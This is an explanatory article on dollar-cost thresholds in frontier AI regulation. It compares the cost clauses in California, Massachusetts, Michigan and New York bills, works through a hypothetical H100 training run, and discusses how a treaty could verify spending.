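# Dollar-cost triggers for frontier AI regulation and the problem of measuring cost across countries

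## What a cost trigger is and what a treaty would need from it

A cost trigger is a legal rule that starts to apply to an AI model, or to the company behind it, once spending passes a stated sum. The best-known example is the $100 million threshold in SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed. Such rules concern frontier models, roughly the largest and most capable AI systems of their day. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes frontier AI as models that exceed all earlier ones in training compute, as well as in data, size and cost, and that may endanger national security. Turning cost into a number that a government can enforce is harder than including it in a description, and getting two governments to agree on that number is harder still.

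### The basic terms

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. During training, a computer runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the output fits the data better. The training run is the continuous computation that produces the finished model's parameters. So defined, it excludes the many smaller experiments that developers carry out beforehand, though a law may still count them.

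Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article on the site of the Institute for Law & AI, likens total compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's speed is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one A100, an older AI chip from the American company NVIDIA that can do 312 trillion operations a second, would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. That chip would need more than half a million weeks to reach 10^26 FLOP. Frontier developers therefore run thousands of chips at once, and the natural measure of what they use is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour.

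A compute trigger applies once the number of operations used to train a model exceeds a stated figure. The European Union's AI Act has one at 10^25 FLOP. The United States had a reporting rule at 10^26 FLOP under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, until President Trump revoked the order. Belfield puts OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Why a regulator would pick money

Companies already keep their books in money, and lawmakers use sums of money to decide which mergers a competition authority must review or which firms must have an audit. A legislator can also explain $100 million to a voter more easily than 10^26 operations.

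The stronger argument for a cost trigger is that it applies to developers who can afford to comply. A developer that can spend $100 million on one model can also afford safety tests and a compliance team, while a university group or a start-up with a tenth of that falls outside the rule without having to apply for an exemption. The clearest statements of this argument come from people defending compute triggers. Heim and Koessler list "cost-tracking" among the virtues of training compute, because the amount of compute is proportionate to its cost and a compute trigger therefore keeps the burden on the best-resourced developers. Belfield expects organisations with more resources to be better able to undergo scrutiny, and expects compliance to cost a small fraction of development. The Institute for Law & AI's article makes much the same point about small companies and academics. In this argument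 compute is a proxy for money, so a regulator mainly concerned with sparing small firms might as well set the threshold as a sum of money.

Cost also remains a better indicator of a developer's size than compute as time passes. Heim and Koessler concede that as chips get cheaper and training methods improve, a growing number of smaller developers will cross any given compute threshold. A developer spending $100 million will still be large, inflation aside. Cost tracks danger much less well than it tracks size, since a wasteful project can be expensive and harmless. This partly explains why SB 1047 paired its dollar threshold with a compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

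### What changes between states

A rough cost figure may be enough within one country, because one regulator issues guidance, one court system settles disputes, and companies report in one currency under one set of accounting rules. States that sign a treaty have no such shared system unless they build one. Belfield proposes building one around an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would harmonise and monitor national regimes, and a companion agreement would bar exports of advanced chips to any state whose regime it had not certified. The regimes in Belfield's proposal are triggered by compute. If the trigger were instead a cost of $100 million, a state could keep a training run away from inspectors by reporting its cost as $95 million rather than $105 million, and a state suspected of misreporting could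 lose its supply of chips.

A cost figure in such a treaty must be comparable and checkable. It is comparable if two states that start from the same facts about a training run get the same answer. It is checkable if each state can test the other's figure against evidence it can obtain, without relying on the other's word. A rule can meet one requirement and fail the other. If the treaty defined cost as whatever the developer paid, for example, two honest accountants with the same invoices might well agree on the figure, but a foreign inspector who saw those invoices would still not know whether the price reflected a side payment or a favour.

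Compute measurements are not fully comparable either. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standardised method for measuring training compute, but argue that the exact details are not critical because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error by a factor of two equals six months of growth. This seems a fair defence of using compute as a domestic filter, which only needs to pick out roughly the right models. The defence is weaker when rivals are arguing about one particular run, and it would be weaker still for a measure with more components to dispute.

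Verification can rely on physical evidence or on paper records. Heim and Koessler point out that outside parties such as cloud companies could confirm how much compute a developer used without revealing its trade secrets. Belfield describes a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. Methods like these can help establish how many chips ran and for how long, but the hardware holds no such evidence of price.

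Governments may not have the relevant records either. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo on the American–Chinese plan for a channel to report AI incidents, argues that leading companies in both countries do not give their governments the information such a channel would carry. No American federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The Chinese state has ample power over the companies but divides oversight among several ministries and agencies, some of them short of technical skill. Spending is somewhat easier to track than incidents, since tax offices at least see company accounts. But those accounts do not normally show what a single training run cost, so a government would have to collect that figure before it could share it.

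### Whether any agreement uses one

As of early December 2026, no international agreement with a cost trigger was known to be in force or under negotiation. The closest thing to a trigger of any kind is in a call that the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026 on behalf of leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the signatories want UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc reports no cost threshold. Such a body might also need a cruder measure, available before training ends, to decide which models to test, because Heim and Koessler argue that capability tests come too late and take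 too much work to serve as the first filter.

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27–28 November 2027. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* lists human control, transparency about risks and incidents, independent assessment, and public benefit as its four safeguards. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* lists similar principles. Neither article mentions a threshold, but Britain's AI Security Institute has not yet published the technical standards it will propose, and those could include one. Britain also has no frontier AI statute whose wording it could offer as a model, because the government is putting international agreement ahead of dedicated legislation at home, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international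 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports.

The American position makes a treaty with any trigger look distant. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reports that the US government planned to press G20 members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. The United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with the United Arab Emirates and eight other countries in November 2026, but The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026) describes it as a commitment to protect sensitive technology, infrastructure and supply chains.

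The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two presidents reached an understanding in November on human control of military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that enforcement powers at the United Nations are still unsettled ahead of a Global Dialogue in May 2027. A cost trigger in a treaty is for now a design problem, because there is no draft text to interpret.

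### The parts of a cost figure

Any figure for the computing cost of a model comes from the same identity:

**cost = activities counted × chip-hours × price per chip-hour, converted into one currency at one date**

The first term settles which computations belong in the total. It can be read as a multiplier on the chip-hours of the final training run, equal to 1 if only that run counts and 1.5 if the rule also counts experiments that used half as many chip-hours in total. Salaries and data licences involve no chip-hours, so a rule that covers them has to add them separately. Chip-hours are a physical quantity. The price may be what the developer paid, what its own machines cost to own and operate, or a notional price that the rule assigns. The conversion matters when a developer pays in yuan or euros and the treaty's trigger is in dollars. The date matters because prices and exchange rates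 change.

Because the terms multiply, modest disagreements compound. Suppose two states differ by 20 percent on each of the four terms (activities, chip-hours, price and conversion). If all the differences run in the same direction, the totals differ by a factor of 1.2^4, or about 2.07, so two states reporting honestly could value the same run at $70 million and $145 million.

### The example run

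A hypothetical training run makes the terms concrete. The example run takes just over 10^26 FLOP, which puts it past SB 1047's compute line and leaves the cost line to decide the matter. It uses H100s, NVIDIA chips that came out in 2022, with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second, and it achieves 40 percent of that peak. The arithmetic has three steps:

- 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour
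- 10^26 ÷ (1.42 × 10^18) ≈ 70 million chip-hours
- $100 million ÷ 70.2 million chip-hours ≈ $1.42 per chip-hour

The run therefore costs exactly $100 million at $1.42 per chip-hour. Spending $100 million on 10^26 FLOP works out to one dollar per 10^18 FLOP, so the break-even price of a chip-hour in dollars always equals the chip's hourly output in units of 10^18 FLOP, which is 1.42 here. A chip that does three times as much work in an hour has a break-even price three times as high.

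NVIDIA lists the H100's peak speed as 1,979 trillion operations a second in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in training, but marks the figure with an asterisk. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a German university's guide to its machines, explains that the figure assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed is half as high. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, uses 989 trillion, the peak for ordinary dense arithmetic. An inspector who copied the larger number from the product page and kept the 40 percent would estimate 35 million chip-hours for the example run and a break-even price of $2.85. NVIDIA also lists twice the speed for 8-bit numbers, so a developer able to train in that format could in principle do the same number of operations in half the hours.

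Utilisation is the share of the peak that goes into operations the model needs. It stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 percent for Meta's largest model of that generation, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,384 H100s. The example run would take about six months on that many chips. *Deep Ignorance* reached 56 percent, but with only 128 chips, which are far easier to keep busy. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21 percent in steady operation on B300s, a newer NVIDIA chip, and 18 percent when the average includes the slow periods after restarts. The table applies these rates to the example run. Its last row is only an illustration because it applies a rate from a different chip to the H100.

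| Utilisation | Where the rate comes from | Chip-hours for 10^26 FLOP on H100s | Price at which the run costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | *Deep Ignorance*, 128 H100s | 50 million | $1.99 |
| 43% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 8,192 H100s | 65 million | $1.53 |
| 40% | Example run | 70 million | $1.42 |
| 38% | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 16,384 H100s, long texts | 74 million | $1.35 |
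| 18% | *Beam Model Technical Report*, B300s, restarts included | 156 million | $0.64 |

Forty percent looks realistic for a large, well-run job on H100s, but not for every developer. At a fixed price of $1.42, the same arithmetic costs $71 million in the top row and $222 million in the bottom row. A cost trigger therefore depends on waste as well as scale, and a developer with better engineers can train the same model while staying below the threshold.

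CodeSOTA's *H100 SXM. Specs, benchmarks, $/hr* (2026), a comparison page that is only a rough guide, showed H100s renting in April 2026 from $1.65 an hour at Vast.ai, a rental marketplace, to $6.88 at Amazon's cloud service. At those rates the example run costs between $116 million and $483 million, so it exceeds the threshold even at the lowest rate. But a customer who wants 70 million hours is unlikely to pay the list price, and a 14 percent discount on the cheapest offer would cut the bill to about $100 million.

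## The cost clauses in American bills from 2024 to 2026

A statute's description of the price determines whether a bulk discount of that kind takes the example run below $100 million. Legislators in California, Massachusetts, Michigan and New York each wrote such a description into a bill in 2024 or 2025. Massachusetts copied California's almost word for word, and New York's first version followed it closely. California and New York then switched to measuring the developer's annual revenue.

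### SB 1047's clause, phrase by phrase

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047, passed both chambers in late August. Developers of a "covered model" would have needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, a written safety protocol and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. Until 2027, a covered model was one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $100 million. Developers had to have "reasonably assessed" that cost using "average market prices of cloud compute", taken "at the start of training". Nearly every phrase in that definition affects the calculated cost.

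A model had to exceed both numbers to be covered. One that took 9 × 10^25 operations and cost $500 million would not have been covered, nor would one that took 2 × 10^26 operations on H100s at 70 cents an hour. "The cost of which" refers to the computing power, so salaries and data licences are excluded. The bill did not specify whether to count only the operations in the final training run or also those in the experiments before it.

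"Average market prices of cloud compute" is a notional price, so a developer that owns its chips, or rents them cheaply from an investor, has to apply the same rate as everyone else. This makes costs easier to compare, but the phrase doesn't specify a chip, a country or a publisher of the average. It is also unclear whether the market includes long bulk contracts. The example run would exceed the threshold at list prices alone, but could fall below it if the average gave enough weight to bulk contracts.

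Fixing the price "at the start of training" prevents a later drop in rental rates from taking a model out of the law halfway through. But nobody knows on that day how many chip-hours the run will take, and several of the bill's duties applied before training began, so the developer had to multiply a known price by a forecast of chip-hours. At $1.65 an hour, the lowest rate that CodeSOTA listed, a developer would have budgeted $83 million for the example run if it expected to use 56 percent of its chips' peak speed, and $116 million if it expected to use 40 percent.

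The last phrase let developers assess the cost themselves, provided they did so reasonably. Developers of covered models had to send the attorney general a yearly statement of compliance. The bill's text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, requires the statement to cover at least the harms the model might cause, the risk that the safety protocol would fall short, and how the signing officer had checked compliance. It does not require the statement to include the cost figure. A developer that assessed its training run at $95 million had no covered model and so did not have to file a statement.

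The attorney general would have had one other source of information, the companies that rent out large computing clusters. These companies would have had to assess whether a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model intended to train one, record how the customer paid, and keep their records for seven years. This seems a decent check on developers that rent, but no outside company would keep such records for a developer training on its own cluster.

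### How the sum entered the bill, and who could change it

The bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 defined covered models by operations and by comparable performance, with no test of training cost. The bill had a $100 million test by 18 June, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). In reply to critics who feared for start-ups, the committee stressed that the bill would affect only models costing over $100 million in computing power, and that only the legislature could change that sum. It also estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

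The final text required California's Government Operations Agency to update the compute threshold by regulation by the start of 2027 and every year after that, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not change the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation. The committee noted that the legislature might have to step in if a model trained with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of mass harm.

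Because the $100 million cost threshold was fixed, the agency could have exempted models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have brought in very few. If the agency had lowered it to 10^25 operations, the European figure, a model just over that line would still have had to cost $100 million to be covered. On H100s at 40 percent utilisation, that means paying more than $14 per GPU-hour.

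Starting in January 2026, the dollar amounts were to change each year with California's consumer price index, rounded to the nearest $100. That index tracks household prices, which are a poor guide to the price of computing, so the adjustment could not have kept the amounts aligned with what they were meant to measure.

### The second sum, for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. In June the bill treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The August text added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, at average market prices when it began. Meeting both tests also moved responsibility for the model from the original developer to whoever had fine-tuned it.

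The two fine-tuning thresholds scale down the main ones by different amounts. The compute threshold is three-tenths of 10^26 operations, while the dollar threshold is a tenth of $100 million. On the example run's hardware, 3 × 10^25 operations take about 21 million chip-hours, which would cost $10 million at 47 cents an hour. At any plausible 2024 price for an H100, a job large enough to meet the compute test would also have met the cost test, so the dollar threshold had almost no effect.

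It did cause a drafting problem with "covered model derivatives", on which the bill also placed duties. In June this category included every copy fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, and in August the drafters attached the $10 million figure to it as well. Read literally, a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $1 million was then neither a new covered model nor, by virtue of the fine-tuning, a derivative of the old one. A court might well have refused to read it that way, since the result would exempt the cheapest modifications. Those can matter a good deal, and the committee had pointed to OpenAI's claim that 50 to 100 training samples begin to change a model's behaviour.

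### Penalties and the veto

The notional price also determined the maximum fines. A developer could be fined up to 10 percent of the market value of the computing power used in training for a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and up to 30 percent for a later one. The June version had used a broader base, the cost of developing the model without labour. For the example run, the maximum first fine is $11.6 million at $1.65 an hour and $48.3 million at $6.88. A developer therefore had a reason to keep its assessment low even when the assessed cost was certain to exceed $100 million.

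Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after what MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* describes as major lobbying campaigns by the technology industry. In his veto message, he asked whether a threshold should rest on the cost and number of computations behind a model, or whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks regardless of both. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. This objection applies to a threshold of 10^26 operations as much as to one of $100 million, and Newsom did not complain that the cost of a training run was hard to work out.

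### Massachusetts and Michigan

Senator Barry Finegold filed the clause again in January 2025 as S.37, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). It keeps the same two pairs of numbers, and the developer still assesses the cost using average market prices. As in California, a state official would update the compute figures every year but could not change the dollar amounts. The bill's term for these amounts is "investment thresholds", but they are based on what the computing would cost to rent, and a developer may have invested much more or less than that.

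Massachusetts would index its threshold to consumer prices in the Boston area, so the two states' thresholds, both initially $100 million, would have differed within a year. Its maximum fines are half of California's, at 5 and 15 percent of the computing cost. California's definition of a derivative includes copies with modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning", while the Massachusetts definition includes copies with modifications "related to fine-tuning". That change would close California's gap for cheaply fine-tuned copies, whether or not anyone intended it to.

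Michigan's HB 4668, which Representative Lightner introduced in June 2025, drops the operations count. The Michigan Legislature's *artificial intelligence safety and security transparency act* (2025) defines a "large developer" as a company that meets two cost tests. It must have developed one foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, with computing power worth at least $5 million and, within the preceding 12 months, one or more foundation models with computing power worth at least $100 million in total. Large developers would have to publish a safety protocol, report on risks every 90 days and hire an outside auditor each year.

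Because the $100 million is a total, 20 models at $5 million each count for as much as one $100 million run. A developer can also drop out of the category if it spends less in a later year. The bill does not make clear whether a model's cost counts in the 12 months when its developer did the computing or in the 12 months when it finished the model, and a run of six months or more could easily span two periods. The bill also does not limit the count to the final training run.

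Michigan's rule prices the computing at prevailing cloud rates in the United States "at the time that the computing power was used". Suppose the rental price of an H100 falls steadily from $1.50 to $1.30 an hour over the example run. California's rule applies the starting price to all 70.2 million chip-hours, which gives $105 million. Under Michigan's rule, the average price is $1.40, which gives $98 million. The run therefore exceeds the cost threshold in California but not in Michigan.

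### New York's RAISE Act

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced New York's bill in March 2025. That first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, defined compute cost as the cost of the compute used to train a model, at average US market prices when training began. Unlike SB 1047, it required large developers to report the total compute cost of their frontier models to the attorney general each year. Fines were to be 5 or 15 percent of that reported total.

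Both chambers passed an amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) on 12 June, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953*. Compute cost in the amended text covers only "the final training run" and must be calculated from average *published* market prices. This is the most precise cost definition in the four states' bills. It excludes earlier experiments and ignores unpublished bulk discounts. At the rental rates listed in April 2026, the example run would exceed the threshold, whatever price its developer had negotiated. Foreign prices are also irrelevant, which is convenient for New York but makes the definition harder to persuade another government to adopt.

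The amendments removed the yearly cost report and replaced percentage fines with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million. They also removed a duty on companies about to train their first frontier model. The remaining duties applied mostly at deployment, when a developer already knows how many chip-hours it has used. This largely avoided SB 1047's forecasting problem, but it also largely removed the chance to apply the rule before a model exists. The bill had no inflation indexing.

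New York also added a rule for distillation, which uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, with no minimum number of operations. At the example run's break-even price, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the main compute threshold.

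The duties fell on a "large developer", a person that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The spending condition matters only for companies that do nothing but distil, because a full-sized frontier model must itself have cost more than $100 million. A company that spends $20 million distilling somebody else's frontier model has a frontier model of its own, but it would become a large developer only with its sixth such model.

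### From cost to revenue

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in September 2025. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations over the RAISE Act with a proposal nearly identical to SB 53. She signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it the following year. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* dates her signature on the rewritten law to 27 March 2026. The version she signed in December was due to take effect after 90 days, on 19 March. New York may therefore have had a cost trigger in force for eight days, unless the second law's change to the effective date was retroactive.

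The rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has no cost test. It defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. Frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Those that, together with their affiliates, had over $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers". They must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same revenue figure.

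Under these rules the price of a chip-hour no longer matters, so the example run makes its developer a frontier developer whether a chip-hour costs $1 or $7. For the same model, a start-up with $300 million in revenue would have the lighter duties, and a company with $600 million would have the heavier ones.

| Instrument | Sum | What counts | Price rule | Indexing | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
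| California SB 1047 | Over $100 million and over 10^26 operations; for fine-tuning, over $10 million and at least 3 × 10^25 | Computing power used in training; not limited to the final run | Average market price of cloud compute at the start of training; no country named | California consumer prices | Vetoed September 2024 |
| Massachusetts S.37 | Same as SB 1047 | Same as SB 1047 | Same as SB 1047 | Boston-area consumer prices | Filed January 2025 |
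| Michigan HB 4668 | At least $5 million for one model and $100 million over 12 months | Computing power used to develop foundation models; not limited to the final run | Prevailing US cloud price when the computing took place | None | Introduced June 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed | Over $100 million per model (with over 10^26 operations) and in total; over $5 million for distilled models | Final training run only | Average published US cloud price at the start of training | None | Signed December 2025; replaced March 2026 |
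| California SB 53 | Over $500 million | Developer's annual revenue | None needed | None in the definition | Law since September 2025 |
| New York S8828 | Over $500 million | Annual gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates | None needed | None in the definition | Signed March 2026 |

Some accounts of the New York law include the old compute-cost test. National Law Review and PYMNTS combine it with the new revenue test, describing a law for developers with over $500 million in revenue whose models cost more than $100 million in compute. A comparison table in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists only the $100 million figure. The definitions that Hochul signed in March 2026 contain neither that figure nor a separate rule for distilled models.

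New York said it made the change for consistency with California. National Law Review traces the revenue test to Hochul's wish to align the two states and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Her approval memorandum set out the negotiated framework, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment because it reduced the patchwork of state rules. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects some relief for companies operating in several states, and notes in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* that the revenue test narrows the group of companies with the heavier duties.

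Politics also played a part. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry, while the sponsors wanted stronger rules. In its findings for the 2026 law, the legislature discusses transparency, incident reporting and catastrophic risk. It does not explain why it removed compute cost from the definitions, nor does it claim that the cost was too hard to measure.

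## Which spending counts towards the total

Of the four states' cost triggers, only the one New York passed in 2025 counted just the final training run. The example run costs $100 million at $1.42 per chip-hour. Counting experiments as well could add $20 million to $300 million by one set of estimates, or more than $900 million by another.

Before the final run, a developer pays for small experiments, for runs that fail or need repeating, and often for synthetic data, which one model generates to train another. It may also train a large "teacher" model so that a smaller one can learn from its output. Other costs include salaries, safety tests and people to write training examples by hand. Some developers start from an open model, whose parameters another company has published, and avoid paying for much of the work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that even the divisions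 of one large company sometimes measure compute differently.

### Experiments and failed runs

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much computing as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. Their multiplier covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. The evidence is thin and comes from older models. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, add at least 14 percent to the computing used for the largest version. The developers of OPT-175B, Meta's replication of GPT-3, put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an open multilingual model, smaller versions took about 63 percent of the total computing, which implies a multiplier of 2.7. The upper estimate of 4 is based on a judgement that a developer might need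 several large experiments before the final run.

More recent evidence suggests a higher multiplier. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on computing for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. Total spending was therefore about 10, 8 and 4.4 times the cost of the final runs, respectively.

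All three multipliers exceed the range in Cottier and colleagues' paper, partly because they are based on a company's yearly research spending, which includes basic research and models it never releases, rather than the cost of developing one model. The figures are also uncertain. Epoch AI, the research institute that produced the OpenAI estimate, relied on press reports of documents shown to investors. Those reports gave $1 billion as one year's share of a research compute cost spread over "multiple years", and Epoch assumed two years to reach $2 billion. Assuming three years would raise OpenAI's total from $5 billion to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to about 8 percent. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, without which it would be nearer 12 percent.

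The table applies each multiplier to the example run at $1.42 per chip-hour. The last column shows how large a final run has to be for the total to reach $100 million.

| What the total covers | Multiplier | Cost of the example run | Final run at which the total reaches $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 1 | $100 million | 10^26 FLOP |
| Model development, low estimate (Cottier and colleagues) | 1.2 | $120 million | 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
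| Model development, median (Cottier and colleagues) | 2.2 | $220 million | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Model development, high estimate (Cottier and colleagues) | 4 | $400 million | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All research computing, MiniMax's ratio (Denain and Wu) | 4.4 | $440 million | 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All research computing, Z.ai's ratio (Denain and Wu) | 8.1 | $810 million | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All research computing, OpenAI's ratio (Denain and Wu) | 10.4 | $1.04 billion | 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP |

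If experiments count towards the total, there is little doubt that the example run exceeds $100 million. It would stay below that only if a chip-hour cost less than $1.19 at the low multiplier, or less than 36 cents at a multiplier of 4, and the cheapest offer in CodeSOTA's April 2026 list was $1.65. Disputes would instead be about smaller models. At OpenAI's ratio, a $100 million trigger would apply to final runs slightly smaller than the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations.

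In the 12-month periods that Denain and Wu examined, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing and Z.ai spent $216 million. MiniMax's final runs cost about $32 million in total, and Z.ai's cost about $27 million. A trigger of $100 million per developer would cover both companies if it counted all research computing, and neither if it counted only final runs. Michigan's 12-month total could be read to count either one.

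The choice of which spending to count can change which of two models is more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, in the final training run but probably more over its whole development, because OpenAI's projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Including experiments in the total also widens the gap between dollars and operations. Denain and Wu point out that research jobs leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because of waiting, debugging and failed jobs. A developer pays for those idle hours, so experiments make up a larger share of its bill than of its operations.

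### Narrow and broad counts

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are large AI developers, favours a narrow count. Its 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute concerns operations and doesn't mention dollars, but a cost rule could borrow its principles. Broadly, the Forum would count an operation if it makes the finished model more capable. It leaves out versions of a model that the developer discards, since the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. It also leaves out recomputation, where a developer saves memory by calculating intermediate results again instead of storing them.

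Excluding recomputation makes more sense in a count of operations than in a count of dollars. Each training step has a forward pass, which runs data through the model, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as much arithmetic. If the developer recomputes the whole forward pass, the recomputation makes up a quarter of all operations. Excluding that quarter would cut the bill for the example run from $100 million to $75 million, even though the developer paid for every hour. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5 percent. In a dollar count, that tolerance would let a developer report a $103 million run as $98 million.

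The argument about discarded versions depends heavily on the word "explicitly". A developer learns from a failed experiment which designs to avoid, and the final model benefits from that knowledge even if it inherits no parameters. A broad count would therefore include the experiment. It would also give developers less reason to relabel work. Under a rule limited to the "final run", a developer might call the first 60 percent of training an experiment and start the official run from the saved parameters. The Forum's approach already covers this case, because the early work is still part of the finished model, but it does not cover spending that a developer moves into a teacher model or synthetic data.

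In a treaty, the narrow count would be easier for inspectors to verify, because they would need to find only one large job on one group of chips. Under a broad count, they would have to trace thousands of small jobs and decide which model each one served, and a single experiment can serve several. A treaty could leave experiments out and set a lower threshold to compensate. At the median multiplier of 2.2, a threshold of $45 million on final runs corresponds to about $100 million of development computing, though the match would be poor for any company whose ratio is far from the median.

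Inspectors could not trace spending to individual models from company accounts alone. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* gives $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, a figure that combines training with running the models for customers. Epoch AI had earlier used press reports to split the 2025 computing bill into $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers. That split covers the whole company, so an inspector would still have to divide the $4.1 billion among models.

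### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a cost of under $6 million for its open model DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) breaks the chip-hours into three stages:

- pre-training, the main stage, on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words): 2,664,000 hours
- further training to handle longer texts: 119,000 hours
- post-training, which shapes how the model responds to users: 5,000 hours

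The total is 2.788 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to $5.576 million, so that figure doesn't measure what DeepSeek paid to use its 2,048-chip cluster.

DeepSeek states that its calculation covers only the official training of V3 and excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which developers remove or change one part of a design to see what difference it makes. The calculation also has no entry for staff or data. Some of the excluded research is easy to identify, because DeepSeek had already tested two of V3's main design features in DeepSeek-V2. Anyone making a broad count would have to decide how much of V2's cost to assign to V3. V3 also learned some of its reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 series of models, and the calculation has no entry for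 training them.

Including the omitted spending would not bring V3 near a $100 million trigger on the estimates above. Multiplying the published figure by 1.2 or 4 gives $6.7 million or $22 million, and applying OpenAI's ratio gives about $58 million. The total would have to be 18 times the published figure to reach the trigger.

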